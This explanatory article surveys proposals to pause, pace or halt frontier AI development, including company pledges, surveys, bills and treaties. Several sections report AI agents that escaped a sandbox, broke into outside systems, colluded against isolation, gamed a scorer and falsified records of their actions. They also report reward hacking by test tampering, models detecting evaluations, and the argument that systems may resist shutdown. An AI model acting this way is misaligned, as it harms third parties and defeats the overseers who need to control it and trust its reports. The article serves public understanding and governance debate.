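# Pausing, halting or attacking AI development: the proposals and the case against them

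## What would be stopped, and why anyone wants to stop it

Proposals to pause or halt AI development target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. These companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which would greatly exceed humans at nearly all such tasks. Nearly all the proposals would let hospitals keep using AI to read scans and firms keep selling today's chatbots. Some opponents of frontier development ask the companies to slow down, others want a national law or a worldwide treaty, and a few argue that states should be ready to destroy the data centres of anyone who breaks the treaty.

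The demand reached a wide public in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made the bleakest version of the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They seemed to be losing the argument until the summer of 2026.

### How a frontier model is made

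To build a frontier model, a company buys chips designed for AI work, each able to do up to about a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second, and connects thousands of them in a data centre with a large supply of electricity and cooling. It then starts a training run. The model begins as an enormous set of numbers, called weights, with random values. The chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any kind of text.

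Engineers then refine the model by training it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they set the model tasks such as programming problems, score its attempts automatically and strengthen whatever led to a high score. The resulting model can work as an agent, running in a loop and using tools such as a web browser until it has finished a job.

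A single arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP. A rule of thumb gives the total for the main run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of words or word-pieces in the training text)

The six comes from one multiplication and one addition per weight when the model predicts a word-piece, plus about four more operations per weight when the chips compute the corrections. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion word-pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model uses only part of its weights at each step, only that part counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which counted as near the frontier in 2025.

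If an H100, a widely used AI chip, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, ten thousand of them could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about twelve days. Sixteen H100s, which Scher and colleagues price at roughly $500,000, would need about twenty years.

This is why governments that want to limit AI look first at compute, the computing power that training consumes. Ten thousand specialised chips are easier to control than an idea for a new training method, which fits in an email, or a finished model, which is a file that anyone with access can copy. The chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and they draw enough power to be noticeable. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI and want a halt, base their whole proposal on locating chips and monitoring how their owners use them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that outsiders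 can see AI projects because training needs many thousands of advanced chips at once, and that this could change.

One reason it could change is algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields, which rises as researchers find better ways to train models. A common estimate is that it triples each year, so a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take a third of that next year and a tenth in a little over two years. Estimates vary enough to matter for a compute cap. If efficiency only doubles each year, the tenfold drop takes more than three years, and if it rises fivefold, about seventeen months. At any of these rates, a fixed cap permits stronger models each year, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as the chips.

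### The argument for danger

The case for stopping begins with how frontier models are trained. Training strengthens whatever internal machinery produced good scores, and engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. Developers cannot yet read that machinery well enough to know what it will aim at in a new situation. It may track what they intended or something that happened to go along with a high score, and the two can look identical during training. Reward hacking is a common example, in which a model assigned to repair a program gets full marks by tampering with the tests. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have tried to train this habit out and have not succeeded.

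A capable system that pursues an aim has a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, whatever the aim is, because either would leave the aim unmet. It could resist without malice or any wish to live, as long as it could foresee the intervention and plan around it. Whether real systems will do this is an empirical question, so the argument, carefully stated, is only that they may.

A malfunction could become a catastrophe if there is no second chance to correct it. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes. But if an AI system surpasses people at strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers, and resists correction, its makers may have no opportunity to study what went wrong. Some faults may also appear only at that level of ability, so years of good behaviour in weaker systems would be poor evidence of how the stronger one will behave.

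This reasoning establishes a possibility but not how likely it is. Barnett and Scher go much further and call loss of control the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon. But people can support a halt without believing that. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, since nuclear power regulators already insist on strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. On this view, the dispute is about whether the chance is closer to 10% or to zero. Some critics object to estimating the chance at all. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof.

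### What AI researchers expect

The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. One question asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces these figures and the question's wording. Across several such questions, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

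AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers gathered in December 2024. The following figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about one in ten, of which it analysed 1,580. On the same question, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen slightly to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 10 is the next one up from 5, so the doubling is a smaller shift than it sounds. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

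These figures are guesses about an event without precedent, and specialists in machine learning have no proven skill at making such guesses. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Portfolio notes that in the same survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. The risk question is also broader than extinction because it includes "disempowerment". The sample probably contains too few people from the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to, and everyone in it answered before the events of 2026. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance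 and still worry more about something else day to day.

Believing in the risk also doesn't settle what to do about it. When asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace than today's, 34% a slower one and 29% the current pace. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% in a year. More research on AI safety had far wider support, at 72%.

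Individual estimates run higher, though they usually come from people who are giving a warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that his colleagues feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers intend), then put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, but added that the risk from present models was low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in founding the field, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" in a BBC interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

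*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no stated time limit, and a press report said Marcus Williams of OpenAI had given 70% within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown came first. People who volunteer an estimate don't represent their profession well. The Harvard study shows how strong this selection effect can be. Before a public event on the subject, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% from researchers on nearly the same question.

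### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report the following month. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and cut the agents off from the internet. From 8 July, the agents used a flaw in an internal service to get around this restriction. They then used login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and disclosed its own role on 21 July.

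The first warning signs came in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the same service. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the agents but advised that the test could continue. A week later OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. The company shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents found a new way through within a day or so. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

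Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. The agents' logged reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their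 own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

METR acknowledges that OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential material. It also acknowledges that there was so much to read that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. Still, OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on the main facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

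The incident is good evidence for part of the argument about danger, namely that training for high scores can produce systems that cooperate to chase the score by means nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that such systems resist correction, because the agents were hiding evidence from a scorer, and no one has reported that they fought an attempt to shut them down. Nothing irreversible happened, and OpenAI contained the agents once it understood what was going on. But it is unsettling that OpenAI noticed nothing until six days after the intrusion had ended.

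The other source of urgency is AI's growing role in AI research. Scher and colleagues observe that by late 2025 some large technology companies already claimed that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running. If AI systems took over that work too, each generation could build a better successor, which would do the next round of research faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues think this might lead to AI far beyond human level within months or a few years, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research run from 2028 to 2033.

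That prospect was once a marginal concern in the field and is now a central one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among its authors, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at universities doubted an explosive speed-up more than those at the frontier companies did, which may reflect better information inside the companies or simply a stronger belief in their own product.

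Researchers disagree about how close AI is to improving itself in this way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 26.2% thought AI could already do so, 21.4% expected it within two years and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. The sample is too small to show much more than disagreement. Advocates of a pause see that disagreement as a reason to prepare early, because a treaty takes years to negotiate and the decisive progress might take only months if the faster forecasts are right.

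### The proposals, from mildest to most drastic

More than 1,250 researchers and executives signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that makes the mildest demand and does not call for a stop. They warn that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier progress deliberately if it needs more time, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for slower development and outside evaluators of the companies' models, according to a Bloomberg analysis carried by Insider.gr. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development in the United States and ban superintelligence.

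Other approaches rely on threats instead of cooperation. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that great powers deter each other from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in such a world and low under an agreed halt, but the ratings are their own judgement and they favour the halt. Scher and colleagues would also have the treaty's members disrupt work on superintelligence elsewhere if pressure failed, so treaties and force are less separate than the rows below suggest.

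| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who enforces it | Named holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to slow down | Nothing yet; governments and companies develop the means to slow the frontier | No term | No one yet; the appeal is to the US government | Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; companies develop more slowly and admit outside evaluators | No fixed term | The companies, at first | Dario Amodei |
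| Fixed-term pause | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023 | Six months | The companies, or governments if they refuse | Future of Life Institute, publisher of the 2023 letter |
| National pause and ban | Advanced AI development; superintelligence | Until federal safety rules exist; the ban on superintelligence is permanent | The US government, through a new agency | Bernie Sanders |
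| Worldwide halt by treaty | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Until it can go ahead safely, perhaps decades | A coalition under the United States and China | Scher and colleagues |
| Deterrence by sabotage (MAIM) | A rival state's bid for AI dominance | As long as the threat remains credible | Each great power against the others | Dan Hendrycks |
| Halt backed by air strikes | Large training runs everywhere | Indefinitely | States willing to bomb data centres that exceed the limits | Eliezer Yudkowsky |

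## Slowing down without stopping: what AI companies and their staff propose

People who favour pacing want AI companies to keep developing, but only as fast as they can show that their systems are safe. Like supporters of a halt, they take the danger seriously, but they think researchers reduce it mainly by working on real models, and that a careful company that stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones.

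Amodei (2026) makes the fullest case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying them for such faults to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do have the faults, so researchers can look for causes and test remedies. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

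Two developments persuaded him that the industry was moving too fast. AI's growing role in building its successors had sped up progress since about the summer. The Hugging Face incident then showed how a swarm of badly aligned agents behaves while it is still too weak to do much damage. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

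Advocates of pacing also argue for preparing early. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a predicament in which each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would rather slow down together. To slow down together, they need agreed measurements, inspectors and an authority that can act on what the inspectors find, and governments can't improvise those in a crisis. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, warns that without early groundwork the world will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse mechanisms.

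### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They want the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The word "automated" limits the request to AI that does AI research. The tools are for use if a slowdown becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so signing committed nobody to slow down.

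The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that akrolsmir saved that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that Amodei signed, as did staff at OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories. By 2 August the list had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). OpenAI also backed the effort as a company, saying in a statement that thezvi reproduces that AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it.

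IFP, a think tank in Washington, has turned the request into recommendations. It wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants national AI institutes to develop verification technology together. But in the same list, it urges Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America. Preparing for a slowdown is compatible with expanding the capacity for faster development, which helps explain why so many people in the industry could sign.

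### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements that include authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) adds the outline of a law.

The evaluators matter most, because without them nobody can check the other promises. They would work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. NDTV Profit reports that they would see offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions on confidential material. Anthropic committed to this in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

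The arrangement has already given outsiders a useful figure for Anthropic's acceleration that doesn't come from Anthropic alone. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated in November that it was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mowshowitz, posting later as thezvi, still complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are giving evaluators less access than employees have, in order to protect trade secrets.

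Rival companies that agree to improve their products more slowly look a lot like a cartel, which is a problem under antitrust law. Amodei therefore wants governments to help with the companies' discussions and grant limited antitrust exemptions for safety work.

The proposed law would also require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, according to a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Authority over internal use is important because a model can do harm before it is released, as one did in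 the Hugging Face attack. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had complied with the federal rules.

Another proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. If each model helped build the next, a company could produce at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait, however fast the research went. The rule would have little effect while each generation takes many months anyway, but it would matter much more if AI cut the work to weeks.

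Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, likes the idea but expects modest results. His group modelled the wait on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even then, the wait delays full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. The distributions are wide and the group wants an outright pause, but the generous assumption works in Amodei's favour. A real rule would have to define "significantly greater", and a company could stay below the threshold by taking a series of smaller steps.

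Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer absurd. If six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a decisive level of capability, he reasons, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car. Amodei answers, in Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, that the company may lengthen the wait and that even a short one keeps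 a new model from starting on its successor at once.

Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping up the pressure on it. He sorts possible agreements into four tiers: banning dangerous uses such as developing biological weapons, requiring safety assessments before release, limiting AI's ability to improve itself, and restricting the overall pace of development. He expects the first two to be easier than a global slowdown. Meanwhile, he supports three bills to tighten export controls. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they would track Nvidia chips sold abroad more closely, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment for China, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

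Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he also says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies slowed down alone, they would probably use up their lead before gaining that much time. His plan therefore needs export controls to lengthen the lead, or China to slow down too. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and resume, slowly, only if negotiations failed and China was set on racing.

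### How a capability checkpoint would work

Amodei prefers to tie the pace of development to what a model can do and how safe its makers can show it to be. Taken together with the testing and blocking powers in his proposed law, a checkpoint would work roughly as follows:

1. Companies or regulators choose a measure of capability and set a threshold before any model reaches it.
2. The company measures each new model as it develops.
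3. When a model crosses the threshold, the company holds it there and neither advances nor deploys it.
4. The company presents evidence of the safety properties that the threshold demands, for instance that people can still monitor what the model is doing.
5. Outside evaluators check the evidence, and check that the company follows the practices it claims to follow.
6. If the evidence is good enough, work continues to the next threshold. If not, the company has to fix the problem, and the government can block the model in the meantime.

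How long a company waits depends on the evidence. One that has invested in safety might pass quickly, while one that hasn't could wait years, so the scheme rewards safety work, which a fixed six-month pause would not.

Choosing the measure is hard. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity captures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N word-pieces that actually came next, then

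perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word-piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity takes little computing power, and it falls fairly smoothly as models grow.

But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, who presented the idea on 22 November, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The missing gains are a serious weakness for a safety threshold, because a model could become much better at breaking into computers through later training while its perplexity hardly changed.

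Evidence of safety is harder still to judge, because some models can detect when they are being tested. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators then have to work out how such a model would behave outside the test. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concedes that well-implemented pacing by risk would be ideal, but warns that risk assessment is subjective and leaves too much room for government incompetence or malice. The group would rather regulate how companies allocate their compute and cap the share that goes to AI research. Amodei replies that companies could get around limits on compute more easily than tests of behaviour. Regulators could use both, since a cap would still slow research if an official accepted weak evidence of safety.

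### A ceiling on superintelligence

Unlike Amodei, Altman and Brockman also propose a limit on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They reason that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, and society would have to decide where to set it. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him, in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

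They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI points out. They also give governments no specific role. Under their plan the laboratories would agree on common standards, whereas Amodei wants legislation.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made an even vaguer statement on 22 November. He wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of AI that improved itself without constraint. He rejected any "handover" of society to AI and called on the industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Wang's post shows how far the worry has spread among executives, but it contains no proposal that anyone could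 hold Meta to.

### What the companies have paused

OpenAI was the first to stop work, and by the end of July Altman was saying that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. Axios reported further details in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and OpenAI gave its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). A wider pause followed in September, which the Press Trust of India attributed to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access during training (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

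Anthropic described its first partial pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In November it delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, and it put off the full internal deployment of another frontier model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused general releases so that safety and security can keep up.

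| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | Did it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards | Altman and Brockman give no restart date |
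| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed term | Unclear |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due in January, or later if safety progress is unsatisfactory |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | No end date given | Not by 30 November |

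Amodei says no incident prompted the pretraining delay. The company used it to move staff to security and monitoring, and he says they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Anthropic gives up part of its lead over OpenAI but continues its research during the delay, so AI as a whole loses very little time.

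### Why critics distrust the companies

The companies profit from the race they warn about. Scientific American noted that Anthropic had made an earlier call for a pause days after filing confidentially to go public, and that sceptics read such warnings as business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November after raising a record $81 billion. When it announced the pretraining delay eleven days later, its shares rose 15.9%. They had fallen the week before and investors had other news to react to, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but the delay clearly didn't cause a sell-off.

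In his defence, Amodei argues that a careful company can lead its competitors to be more careful too. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. The agreement on evaluators supports his argument, since Altman matched the promise within a day. But Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

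Anthropic's record on pausing is harder to defend. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to the abilities of its models, the company used to pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition excuses the company from pausing in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If a few months don't count as a significant lead, Amodei's own description of the industry implies that the company would seldom have to pause.

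Other companies had kept similar discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most used phrases such as "may consider" when they discussed pausing, and that it was unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

Amodei argues that abandoning the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. The November delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a rule that forces it to, but the company chose the length of the delay itself and could have chosen not to delay at all.

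The companies concede much of the criticism about enforcement. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he defends voluntary standards as a stopgap because laws take time and AI is moving fast. Altman and Brockman say they paused in September at "a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and they want shared standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage.

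Legislation would help only if regulators could tell good evidence from paperwork. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and kept another as its real policy, and he doubts anyone could write a reporting rule that a determined company couldn't game. Amodei's proposed power to block a model therefore matters more than the reports and tests that come before it. Under the voluntary arrangements, METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but it can't stop a training run.

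## Calls for a moratorium: open letters, protest groups and bills in Congress

People who want a moratorium don't trust the companies to set their own pace. They want a limit that applies to every developer, with either a fixed term or a condition for resuming work. In 2023 they asked the companies to pause voluntarily. By September 2026 they had a bill in Congress under which executives could face up to 20 years in prison.

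### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Other AI research could continue.

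More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter early on. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, they included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The total later passed 30,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

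The signatories didn't say how to measure "more powerful". OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so a rival could not have worked out when its own system was about to exceed GPT-4. Six months was also very little time to develop rules that make a system safe beyond a reasonable doubt, since they would need reliable alignment, which researchers still can't provide.

No laboratory paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. The company might therefore have lost little by agreeing to pause, but it kept developing GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, and Google released its first Gemini models in December.

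Governments didn't impose a moratorium either, though they started to take notice. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and in November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. The letter probably helped, but ChatGPT had already drawn politicians' attention to AI, and the two effects are hard to separate. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

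### From six months to "not until"

FLI tried again in October 2025 with the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Richard Branson, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon.

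The old terms no longer made sense. A six-month pause would end on schedule whether or not anyone had solved the problem, and a company that had complied could then resume with the same unsafe methods. The GPT-4 threshold was also out of date. Several companies had passed it by late 2025, so keeping it would have meant asking them to undo two years of work. A condition for resuming avoids both problems because it depends on what people know about safety.

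Signatories also need to agree on less when the proposal is to prohibit something nobody has built. Bannon and Branson don't have to agree about chatbots, copyright or jobs to agree that companies shouldn't build a machine nobody can control. This makes the coalition broad, but it has settled very little about immediate practical steps.

A ban that lasts until there is a scientific consensus could also last forever. Nobody has said who would declare that consensus or how much dissent it could tolerate. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers split almost evenly between wanting faster and slower progress than today's, and a field that divided on speed will not agree soon on whether superintelligence is safe. According to *Superintelligence ban*, opponents also object that no precise threshold separates advanced AGI from superintelligence, which would make a prohibition hard to define and enforce.

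That objection matters to supporters too. If a ban covers only superintelligence, companies can train systems right up to a threshold that nobody can locate, and recursive self-improvement might then push a system past it within months. A workable ban therefore has to stop development earlier, which again raises the problem of choosing a threshold.

### Protesters and lobbyists

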